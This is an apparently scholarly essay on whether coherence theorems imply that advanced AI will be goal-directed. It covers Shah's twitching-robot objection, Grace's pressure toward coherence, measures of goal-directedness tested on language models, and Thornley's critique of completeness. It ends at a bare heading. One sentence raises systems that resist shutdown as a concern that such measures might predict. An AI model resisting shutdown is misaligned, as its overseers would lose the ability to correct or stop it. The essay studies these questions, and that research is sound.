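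The most obvious way to settle what counts as an outcome is to define utility functions only over states of the world, so that the agent cares which state it is in but not how it got there. Under this restriction, the traveler's preferences are circular, and it seems to be what Yudkowsky had in mind in his pizza example. But Ngo points out that it also rules out sensible goals. An author may want at least one person to read a book in every year of the next thousand, and no single state of the world contains enough information to tell whether that happened. A musician may want to play a whole song, not just play the last note and falsely remember the rest.

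The restriction may not exclude much. The traveler who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip, so the state is new. An agent that is indifferent between all states can also do anything it likes. Indifference is rare if one draws utility functions at random from a continuous distribution, but that assumes something about which functions are likely. And if the agent is uncertain about the world, strange enough initial beliefs can make any finite record of its actions look sensible. To exclude these cases, someone has to say which differences between states matter, how much indifference is too much and which beliefs are reasonable. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He later added that he was no longer confident his definitions were useful,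 but still stood by the broad argument.

One proposal in the discussion that followed was to group histories together when nothing that shapes the agent, such as its training, would distinguish them. Two random sequences of twitches would then count as the same outcome, so a utility function could not favor one over the other. This blocks Shah's construction for the robot. However, deciding which histories to group together requires an empirical theory of what shapes agents.

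### Short explanations and scarce resources

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* but thinks it misses a connection. Every system maximizes some utility function, but that fact is useful for predicting only some systems. The easiest way to guess a chess program's next move is usually to consider what a player trying to win would do. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the twitching robot just as well as one that models the whole universe and picks the highest-utility action, and it is much shorter. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior does so by treating it as an expected-utility maximizer.

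This adds a standard of explanation to the theorem. The 0/1 function fails the standard because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the robot will do. Fernandez compares using it as an explanation to explaining a misfortune by saying the neighbor is a witch. Program length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, so people who use different languages will roughly agree about which systems are goal-directed. Fernandez also gives a less formal version in which the best model is the one most useful to a particular person with limited time.

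Shah's main objection applies to the less formal version. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops are trying to do something, and they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Fernandez could answer that the shortest program for predicting a laptop doesn't treat it as an agent, but the shortest program is very hard to find for any complicated system. Testing whether a maximizer model predicts a proposed AI system well also requires knowing a good deal about how the system will behave, and someone who knows that much may be able to say directly whether it will deceive people. Later researchers turned related ideas into numerical measures of goal-directedness.

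Wentworth's repair starts from resources, such as money or energy, the things money pumps take away. As he reads them, coherence theorems assume that such resources exist and that the system generally does better with more of them. The system counts as preferring X to Y if it will spend resources to get from Y to X. If it could have reached the same state with fewer resources in every possible case, it has wasted resources and is not an expected-utility maximizer in the relevant sense. By this test, a robot that drains its battery by twitching and achieves nothing else is wasteful.

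Limited resources are everywhere, so Wentworth expects the theorems to yield real predictions even about a bacterium swimming in search of food. The predictions might be false, which would also be informative. Shah agrees that the theorems have content here, but only if the system has no preferences about how the resources themselves are used and cares about other things that the resources can help it get. Both assumptions are easy to make about a bacterium and energy but harder to defend for every possible advanced machine. Wentworth himself says that the theorems don't include the argument that useful resources will exist.

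### Grace's case for a pressure toward coherence

Grace (2021) objects in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that Shah's argument is about logical implication, while a forecast needs only probabilities. Coherence may be compatible with every behavior and still make some behaviors much more likely than others.

Her reason is that coherence depends on what happens inside a system as well as on what it does. She asks us to imagine that the twitching creature, whom she calls Alex, has actual preferences and beliefs. An observer can invent a utility function that makes Alex's twitches optimal. But if Alex doesn't care about that sequence of twitches, and can notice and correct the conflict, Alex will start to behave differently. In another example, two couples sit in parked cars, one happy to be there and the other unable to agree whether to go to the mountains or the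 sea. Their cars are behaving identically, but we expect the second couple to drive off eventually.

In a more realistic case, an assistant program manages a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. An observer could suppose that the program prefers this exact series of deals, or prefers agreeing to things. But if it really prefers its user to have a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change. Grace identifies three ways change might happen: the agent may reform itself, its makers may correct it, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it.

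She expects this reform to make agents more goal-directed as well, for reasons also given on the AI Impacts page. For example, an AI system that starts out caring about money, points or clicks is more likely to end up pursuing them skillfully than to come to value an elaborate sequence of twitches.

Grace also denies that her disagreement with Shah is only about the word "goal-directed". Some behavior poses no danger to humanity, so a property compatible with all behavior can't imply danger. The original argument gives a reason to expect danger and Shah's objection removes that reason, so the disagreement is about the physical world.

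The pressure is evidently not overwhelming, since people still violate independence in the Allais gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though computers have done other things much faster than evolution did. In a note, she doubts that an incoherent creature must want to reform by its own standards. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They could trade $2 for an apple, then the apple for $1, without minding either trade. They could then conclude that they lost a dollar for nothing, or that a dollar more or less doesn't matter, and their preferences don't determine which is right.

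Ngo replied that we lack an account of what it would mean for a real agent to be a coherent expected-utility maximizer, and that showing coherence to be probable would not supply one. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but she suggests that what makes something inside a system a preference is that it tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That describes behavior, so Shah's objection applies again. Ngo compares utility to the "health points" of a video game character, who dies when they run out. One could prove theorems about health points, and they are related to real health, but a surgeon who designed an artificial liver to maximize them would go badly wrong.

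Another participant answered that if a theorem showed doctors how to use health points to decide which patients to treat first, it would be a great advance, even without a definition of "damage". Ngo agreed about that use and said economists use utility similarly. His worry was about people who design AI systems and need to understand how those systems work inside. This is Carnap's point that an exact concept can be adequate for one purpose and not for another.

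Shah replied that Grace had mistaken his target. He accepts that coherence arguments work if one assumes that an agent cares about things and that these things are fairly simple, but he denies that the arguments can show that an intelligent system must care about anything. Grace then distinguished systems with weak goals from those with strong goals, and she and Shah found that they mostly agreed. Coherence can push a system from weak goals toward strong ones, but it probably has no effect on a system with no goals, and neither of them knew how strong the push is in between. A good part of their dispute turned out to be about words, in particular about which step of the argument "coherence" was supposed to support.

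### Why behavior and simplicity do not fix preferences

Grace's argument relies on a system's real preferences, which outsiders usually infer from behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether this inference is possible when the agent makes systematic mistakes. The paper was motivated by AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them.

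"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each state. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's good reasoning and biases. The person's behavior is then π = p(R). The paper assumes the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so watching for longer could not help. Even then, any reward function is compatible with the behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π.

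That planner looks contrived, and the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward function. They then consider three explanations that nobody would take seriously:

- The person follows π regardless of reward, and the reward is always 0.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else. This is Shah's utility function again.
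- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

A short program can build any of these three explanations from π. Every correct explanation must contain enough information to produce π, so none of the three can be much longer than the shortest correct one.

They also prove that simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative. If p and R explain the behavior, then so do −p and −R, because the two sign changes cancel, and the programs for the two pairs have almost the same length. For example, someone who keeps buying chocolate may love it and be good at getting what they love, or hate it and be good at getting what they hate.

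These results hold for any "reasonable" programming language. The restriction is needed because one could always design a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is considerably more complex than the contrived ones, partly because people's judgments about rationality vary. They cite Slovic and Tversky's experiment with the Allais gambles as evidence of this variation. The conjecture is open to challenge, because the sensible explanation may also be the shortest way to generate the behavior. Physicists similarly rely on simplicity to choose laws of nature, even though one could always replace the laws with a list of everything that happens. Even if the challenge succeeds, simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because the two are equally simple.

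The result limits what Fernandez's test can show. Modeling any system as a maximizer of the 0/1 function takes only a little extra code. His test can still separate the chess program from the robot if it requires the maximizer model to be clearly shorter than a direct description of the behavior. But it may not identify the chess program's goal, since a model in which the program's goal is to lose and it is terrible at it would be about as short.

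People constantly infer one another's desires, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for assumptions that don't come from observation, such as what counts as roughly rational behavior. Their proofs use only the policy as evidence, so examining the mechanism that produces it might rule out many contrived explanations. But an investigator would still have to decide which part of the mechanism is the reward, the question Ngo put to Grace.

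### What an observation could decide

Shah's construction is a short proof, so no observation could support or refute it. But a biologist could test Wentworth's claim about bacteria by measuring how much energy a bacterium uses to reach different nutrients and checking whether it regularly uses more than it needs to.

Grace's pressure toward coherence is the most promising target for an experiment. AI Impacts lists conditions under which a system would reform itself, and an experimenter could vary several of them. They could build many copies of the gym assistant, let only some revise their own rules, and vary the cost of inconsistency from a cent to hundreds of dollars. If the copies that could revise their rules stopped overpaying, and did so sooner when the losses were larger, that would be evidence of the pressure and of its strength. The experimenter could then test whether the reformed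 copies had also become better at getting their users cheap memberships in unfamiliar situations, as Grace would predict, or had only learned to refuse that series of offers.

The gym assistant has something like preferences because its designer put them there. Shah doubted that the same was true of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and questioned whether it could be described as caring about things. Two researchers could agree on what GPT-3 would write in reply to any prompt and still disagree about whether it cares about things, if one required a stable aim across many prompts and the other accepted an aim that lasted for a single reply.

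## Rival measures of goal-directedness applied to the same systems

Ngo suggested discussing goal-directedness instead of coherence, but he did not formally define the term. Several groups have tried to quantify it. Two of the three measures below start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can reasonably describe something as having goals when doing so helps predict its behavior, as it does for Fernandez's chess program. Assuming that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, by contrast, does not improve on the predictions of Newton's laws.

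### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for the same behavior. A device explanation is a table of reactions, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it, with some rate of error. The observer starts out equally confident in both kinds, watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

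P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over a list of candidate goals and over possible error rates. M_d is the probability of the same actions if the system is a device, averaged over possible tables of reactions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four colored balloons, with one candidate goal for each balloon, such as "reach the red balloon". When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favored the agent explanation by about 900 to one. The method also classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, although Orseau and colleagues admit that one might be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls. The choice of candidate goals partly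 determined that result, because avoiding walls was not one of the four.

In a more general version, close to Fernandez's proposal, the observer considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. But a device program can contain a general routine for working out what an agent would do. The device explanation is then longer than the agent explanation by at most the length of that routine, so the evidence for "agent" has a fixed upper limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing slow programs as well as long ones.

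### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the device explanation and compare the agent explanation with random choice. They take a utility function U and ask how someone pursuing it would act at every level of competence. For each level of expected utility that is possible, they find the policy that reaches it while being as random as it can be otherwise. For a single decision d in situation s, these policies have the form

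π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum runs over all available actions d′. The number β measures competence: at zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. The score, called MEG for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", measures how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the system's actual policy π than random guessing does:

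MEG = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions. For a series of decisions, the terms add up.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" illustrates maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) with a mouse that has cheese on its left or its right. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time, and its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A system scores zero for any goal that it cannot affect.

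When the goal is unknown, the score is the highest that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. If the class includes utilities over the system's own actions, Shah's 0/1 construction gives every deterministic policy the maximum score. So MacDermott and colleagues measure goals over other variables, such as positions on a grid, and warn that scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little.

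They also tested MEG on a small windy grid with a cliff, using policies that were optimal for reaching a target area. With a target of one square, the score for the true goal was 37.8. With three squares it was 16.8, because many policies reach an easy goal by accident. The score for an unknown goal stayed between 32 and 36, since the optimal policy always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked like it was pursuing a narrower goal.

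### Counting only what a model could have done

A weak chess player may be trying as hard as a strong one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures mix up effort and skill. (Tom Everitt also worked on MEG, and Rohin Shah, who raised the objection about the twitching robot, is another of the authors.) They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

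GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of capabilities − random score)

A model that does as well as it can gets 1, even if it does the task badly. A model that performs at chance gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative number.

The score a model would get with full use of its capabilities is hard to estimate. In one task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The experimenters first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block and record its errors. Then they simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose towers built from random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers average 17 cm and the model's average 16.5 cm. GD is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

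Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each version. Besides the tower task, the models had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, build such towers despite random disruptions, and do all of this without knowing the heights. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have reached it within the margin of error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers.

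The ranking of models was roughly the same across the four tasks, and it largely matched how persistently models rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. For the Gemini models, the experimenters also tested whether long conversations explained the gap, by leading the models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length did not fully explain it.

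These results depend on the assumption that a small task demands less motivation than a large one. The experimenters also measured only how well models pursued the goal stated in the prompt. A model trained to finish quickly may be pursuing speed very well when it stops measuring.

### One thermostat under three measures

Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artifact that supports a description in terms of goals, so it makes a good test case. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the thermostat turns the heater on or off. It earns +1 for the choice that brings the room closer to the set temperature and −1 for the other. An observer watches 20 decisions, ten in a cold room and ten in a warm one.

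The agent-or-device comparison assumes that the thermostat's only possible goal is to keep the room near the set temperature, and that every error rate is equally likely in advance. If the thermostat is an agent, the probability that it makes all 20 choices correctly is then 1/21. A device explanation needs a separate chance of switching on for each of the two temperatures, so it gives the same record a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is therefore 121/142, or 85%. MEG and GD work as they did for the mouse and the towers, with MEG given per decision.

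| Thermostat | Probability of "agent" | MEG | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 85% | 0.69 | 1 |
| Right 80% of the time because its sensor is faulty | 71% | 0.19 | 1 |
| Right 80% of the time although its sensor is perfect | 71% | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Always wrong because someone wired it backward | 85% | 0.69 | −1 |
| Switches at random | 66% | 0 | 0 |

Only GD distinguishes the thermostat with the faulty sensor from the one with the unreliable switch, because only GD factors out capability. To do this, someone has to test the sensor separately. MEG would also distinguish them if the analyst counted the sensor's reading, rather than the room's temperature, as the thermostat's input. The thermostat with the faulty sensor always acts correctly on its reading, so its MEG would rise from 0.19 to 0.69.

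The backward thermostat gets the highest possible MEG score because it always does the opposite of what the goal requires, which makes its choices perfectly predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out this property and say that giving worse-than-random policies a minus sign would remove it. The agent-or-device comparison has the same property here because it allows an error rate of 100%. If the observer ruled out error rates above 50%, the comparison would almost certainly classify the backward thermostat as a device.

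The 66% for random switching comes from comparing only two explanations, both of them poor. The agent explanation is rated more likely because it has one unknown number, while the device explanation has two. In Orseau and colleagues' own experiment, which had different candidate goals and reactions, a randomly moving triangle was rated 92% likely to be a device.

Adding candidate goals can also move two of the measures in opposite directions. If the observer considers ten equally likely goals, nine of which predict the working thermostat's behavior no better than chance, the observer's probability that the thermostat is an agent falls from 85% to 37%. MEG uses the best-fitting goal, so adding goals can raise it but never lower it. A heater stuck on scores 0 for keeping the room near the set temperature, but 0.69 once "make the room as hot as possible" is on the list.

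The difference between a faulty sensor and a lack of effort also arises in language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids. They trained a separate program to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid, including the walls, the goal and its own position, from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, since even random errors in a map will make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the model's moves also fit the reconstructed grids slightly less well than the real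 ones.

They also found a distraction that would barely show up in a score for reaching the goal. When they put a useless key on the grid, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect the model had learned from games that keys mean progress.

### Goals and the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. One of their arguments concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. These goals all predict the same run through the maze, and one can add to any goal a condition that the behavior so far does not test. An experimenter can distinguish some of these goals by swapping the cheese,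 but has to decide which differences are worth testing.

Another argument is that an agent's goal is harder to identify when it interacts with other agents. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from the cheese as a bluff. Judging that mouse's goal therefore requires a model of its beliefs about the other mouse, which also has beliefs about the first. Rajcic and Søgaard say that exact calculation soon becomes impractical, and that the simplifications needed to make calculation practical restrict which goals the analyst can find.

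Their most general argument is that the measures don't fit the philosophy behind them. On Dennett's view, several descriptions of a system's goals can be equally good if each predicts well in its own context. Someone who accepts that view has to treat the score as a measure of how well the system fits a particular modeling framework, not of a property inside the system. Looking inside the system may not help. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second program given only their raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This is fairly weak evidence against looking inside in general, because raw weights are an unpromising source and Arghal and colleagues recovered a good deal from activity during the task.

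The best reply is that the score is relative but not arbitrary. A train's speed is also relative, but people who agree on what to measure it against get the same answer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency needs a reference frame, which specifies where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and what counts as the source of an action, a meaningful goal and adaptation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the worry about interpretation in a similar way, saying that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. Orseau and colleagues had themselves called their definition relative.

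Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is about how to choose the frame. No exact rule converts a GD of 1 into a MEG of 0.19 the way physics converts a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by their power to predict or explain, but leave the question open.

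### Maximizing utility or making predictions come true

All three measures model an agent as something that pursues a reward or utility, more or less well. Levine's active predictor, whose goal is a distribution g over observations, instead chooses the policy that minimizes

Σ E[−log g(x_t)] − Σ I(z_t; x_t).

The first sum is how surprising the agent expects its observations x_t to be, measured against what it wants to observe. The second is how much it expects to learn from those observations about the world's hidden state z_t. The agent would be a utility maximizer if it had only the first sum.

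The second sum affects measurement. Suppose a mouse detours to sniff an empty corner before going to the cheese, and the detour can't help it find cheese. A utility maximizer that wants only cheese would not make the detour, so the detour lowers the mouse's MEG. An active predictor might make it because it values the information directly. Whether an observer sees the detour as a mistake therefore depends on which kind of agent the observer expected.

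### Clear cases and new settings

One way to choose between measures is to check them against cases everyone agrees on. A stone should score low and a chess program high. Orseau and colleagues validated their method in roughly this way, and say it would be informative to compare its results with people's judgments. Such checks can eliminate a bad measure, but they are least useful where the measures disagree. For example, people have no settled opinion on whether a thermostat wired backward is strongly goal-directed, not goal-directed at all, or directed against its goal.

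Predicting behavior in new settings is a more demanding test. Levine imagines connecting a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The thermostat then cools the room it used to warm, because it doesn't track what its switch does. We would have much better reason to say that a system wants a warm room if it detected the change and reversed its choices. But the two systems might behave identically before the rewiring, in which case any score based only on that behavior would be the same for both. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG may not carry over when conditions change and suggest measuring it under such changes.

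An experimenter could score many systems on each measure in one setting, then rewire the controls or block the usual route and see which score best predicts which systems still reach the goal. The consistent ranking that Everitt and colleagues found is a step in this direction, but all their tasks involved stacking blocks, and they would like to see hundreds of tasks across dozens of domains. The comparison should also include task performance, because a measure of goal-directedness that predicts no better than performance would add nothing.

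Such an experiment could clearly show which measure best predicts a particular kind of behavior. GD might best predict which assistants work carefully, while MEG, measured under interventions, might best predict which systems get around obstacles. A company choosing an assistant would then have reason to use GD, and someone worried about systems that resist shutdown would have reason to use MEG.

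## The dispute over whether agents must have complete preferences

The argument about AI starts from the premise that any agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies. For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety cited "coherence theorems" in support of this premise. In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the cited results in *There are no coherence theorems*. He reserves the term for theorems that would establish the premise, and he concludes that there are none.

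### What the cited theorems assume

Four of the results he examined bear most directly on the premise.

| Result | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences between lotteries satisfy all four axioms, including completeness | Some utility function represents the preferences |
| Savage's theorem | Preferences satisfy a similar set of axioms, with no probabilities given in advance | Some combination of probabilities and utilities represents the preferences |
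| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief break the laws of probability | Some set of bets that the agent would accept guarantees a loss |
| Complete class theorem | Preferences are complete and transitive, and no available policy dominates the agent's policy | The policy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem are representation theorems, and neither involves losses. Dutch book arguments involve losses but constrain only beliefs, so an agent whose beliefs obey the laws of probability can still have circular or incomplete preferences.

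The complete class theorem comes closest to the premise. Suppose a commuter scores carrying an umbrella 5 in both rain and sunshine, and leaving it at home 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. We can plot each policy as a point, with its score in rain on one axis and in sunshine on the other. The policies and their random mixtures fill a region. If none of them dominates a given policy, its point lies on the region's outer edge, and a straight line can touch the region there without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives probabilities of rain and sunshine for which the policy is best. But the plot needs a number for every outcome, and an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't supply those numbers, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

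Thornley finds the same omission in Omohundro's 2007 derivation, which treats any non-circular preferences as a complete ranking. He also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume complete preferences, as Gustafsson says in a footnote. If nothing supports completeness, those arguments don't establish the other axioms either.

### The sweetening test

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options either because it is indifferent or because its preferences are incomplete. He says we can distinguish the two cases by adding a small bonus to one option, since an indifferent agent would then prefer the improved option, while an agent with incomplete preferences might still have no preference. This is his reply to the argument that completeness holds automatically because an agent that has to choose between two things will choose one of them,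 and must be indifferent if its choice varies.

Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes containing $10 each will prefer either one if it contains an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with a dollar. If so, that person has a preferential gap between the egg and the album, which means they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent between them. A much larger bonus might settle the choice, but completeness rules out even small gaps.

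No utility function can represent this pattern. If we treated the gap as indifference, the egg would have the same utility as the album, and so would the egg with a dollar. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, but the person prefers the egg with the dollar.

### A money pump and a rule that blocks it

Let A be the egg, B the album and A− the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A−, and it has a preferential gap between A and B and between A− and B. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the following money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

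- *Node 1.* The agent holds A. It can keep A and stop, or swap it for B and continue. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may swap.
- *Node 2.* The agent holds B. It can keep B or swap it for A−. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may swap again.

An agent that makes both swaps follows a dominated strategy, because it ends up with A− when it could have kept A, and it knew about both offers from the start. However, its preferences didn't require either swap.

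Thornley proposes a rule that such agents never choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. An agent that gave up A at node 1 must then refuse A− at node 2. It keeps B, and loses nothing by its own standards because it didn't prefer A− to B.

The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes forced an agent to take the worse of two options. Thornley shows that this never happens if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, but the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Everything the agent could get by turning down X was therefore worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

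Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a 90% chance of $200, loses, and is then offered $49. Refusing the $49 because it is less than the $50 would be silly. After a reader raised a case like this, Thornley restricted the rule to situations in which the agent has learned nothing new since turning down the earlier option.

The rule as worded also lets an agent miss a sure improvement. Suppose the agent can keep A, or swap it for B and then swap B for A+, the egg with an extra dollar. If it keeps A, it misses the extra dollar but doesn't break the rule, because it hadn't turned anything down before its first choice. Thornley makes this criticism of an earlier policy of Wentworth's, to trade only for something one strictly prefers. To be sure of avoiding the mistake, the agent has to compare whole plans in advance.

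Gustafsson answers rules of this kind with a premise he calls decision-tree separability, which holds that only the options still open should guide a choice. It implies that swapping B for A− at node 2 can't be irrational. But making both swaps is irrational, and he assumes that any irrational series of choices contains at least one irrational choice, so the swap at node 1 must be irrational. From this he derives a general requirement to keep A in such cases, and he uses it to build a longer money pump in which an agent's incomplete preferences force it into the loss.

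This may work as an argument about rationality, but Thornley points out that a forecast about AI needs a different premise, that advanced systems will actually ignore the options they have passed up. Any system that follows his rule is a counterexample, and following the rule only requires remembering which options the system has turned down.

Some people reject separability even as a standard of rationality. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* argues that agents sometimes do better by considering more than the options still open to them. In a well-known example, a driver will rescue a stranded traveler only if the traveler is someone who will pay on reaching town. Once the traveler is in town, paying brings no further benefit, but only travelers who would pay anyway get the ride.

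### Avoiding circles is not enough

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that he could fill in the missing steps himself. He said the usual money pump, which charges an agent a penny per swap, would deal with circular preferences. If the agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a circle, since the agent shouldn't object. Adding the complete class theorem would then give at least one coherence theorem.

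Thornley answered that an agent with gaps can object by following his rule. He added that the penny-a-swap argument rules out only circular preferences, while the theorem requires the stronger condition of transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

Other readers tried to strengthen the pump. If the agent is indifferent between A and C, it pays $1 to move from C to B and $1 to move from B to A, then accepts $1 to go back to C, for a net loss of $1. If it has a gap between A and C, it may refuse the dollar to go back. But it might start by choosing C over A, then pay a penny to switch to B and another to switch to A, and end up two cents poorer than if it had chosen A at the start.

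An agent that foresees these offers knows that choosing C will leave it with A minus two cents, so it chooses A and avoids the loss. Thornley later became less sure that forecasts about AI should assume such foresight, and he allowed that there might be some reason to expect advanced systems to have transitive preferences.

The agent with foresight also behaves strangely. It would pay a penny to take A at the start, since A minus one cent is better than A minus two cents. Without the later offers, though, it might choose C even when A was free. The agent is in effect paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but he noted that the agent never settles for something worse than another available option. A reader who finds the behavior self-defeating can reasonably argue that the definition of a dominated strategy is too narrow.

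That exchange also produced the weaker claim that an agent with transitive strict preferences but gaps in its preferences may act as if it had several utility functions and picked one at random before each series of choices. It prefers A to B when every function ranks A higher, and it has a gap when the functions disagree. Thornley said that this roughly matched an existing theorem.

Yudkowsky was still unconvinced, and compared Thornley's example to pointing at a rock and saying the theorem doesn't apply because the rock has no preferences. He wanted an example of a powerful system that steers the future, is incoherent and yet isn't dominated. Thornley replied that a rock counts as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete, and that his agent could be as powerful as anyone liked. Neither offered a sense of "incoherent" that the other accepted.

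### The quarrel over the phrase "coherence theorem"

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, objected to the title of Thornley's essay. He said that theorems about coherent agents obviously exist and that Thornley had ruled them out by definition. In the same way, he argued, one could define a "voting impossibility theorem" as a proof that every voting system has certain defects, then conclude that there are none because Kenneth Arrow's theorem makes assumptions that some systems don't meet. Habryka also doubted that many of the writers Thornley quoted had made so strong a claim.

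Thornley was willing to let people use the phrase "coherence theorem" more broadly. If von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem counts as one, then coherence theorems exist, but the premise of the argument about AI is still unproven.

Shah disputed Thornley's definition by proving a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and a negative price means the agent must be paid to move. Suppose also that the prices on a round trip never add up to more than zero, so nobody can profit by leading the agent in a circle. If the agent would pay to move from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it must then demand payment to move from the third back to the first, since otherwise someone could profit from the round trip. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it only rules out circular preferences.

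They then found that they agreed on the mathematics: an agent with complete and transitive preferences must either act as an expected-utility maximizer or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. Shah thinks it is harmless to leave out the condition that preferences are complete and transitive, because English summaries of theorems routinely omit assumptions. He would rather writers drew attention to another assumption, that the AI system has goals at all. Thornley replies that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

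I think Thornley is right about this. The omission matters because a reader who grants the assumption has already accepted much of the conclusion. It also did practical harm, if Thornley is right that it led researchers to overlook systems with gaps in their preferences as a possible route to safety.

Habryka's more substantial challenge was to describe a powerful, economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and isn't obviously foolish. Another participant suggested a system that doesn't work out every comparison because that would take too much computation, and one that learns human values along with their gaps. Both are plausible, but a skeptic can reply that such systems would complete their preferences as they became more capable.

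### Whether agents gain by closing their gaps

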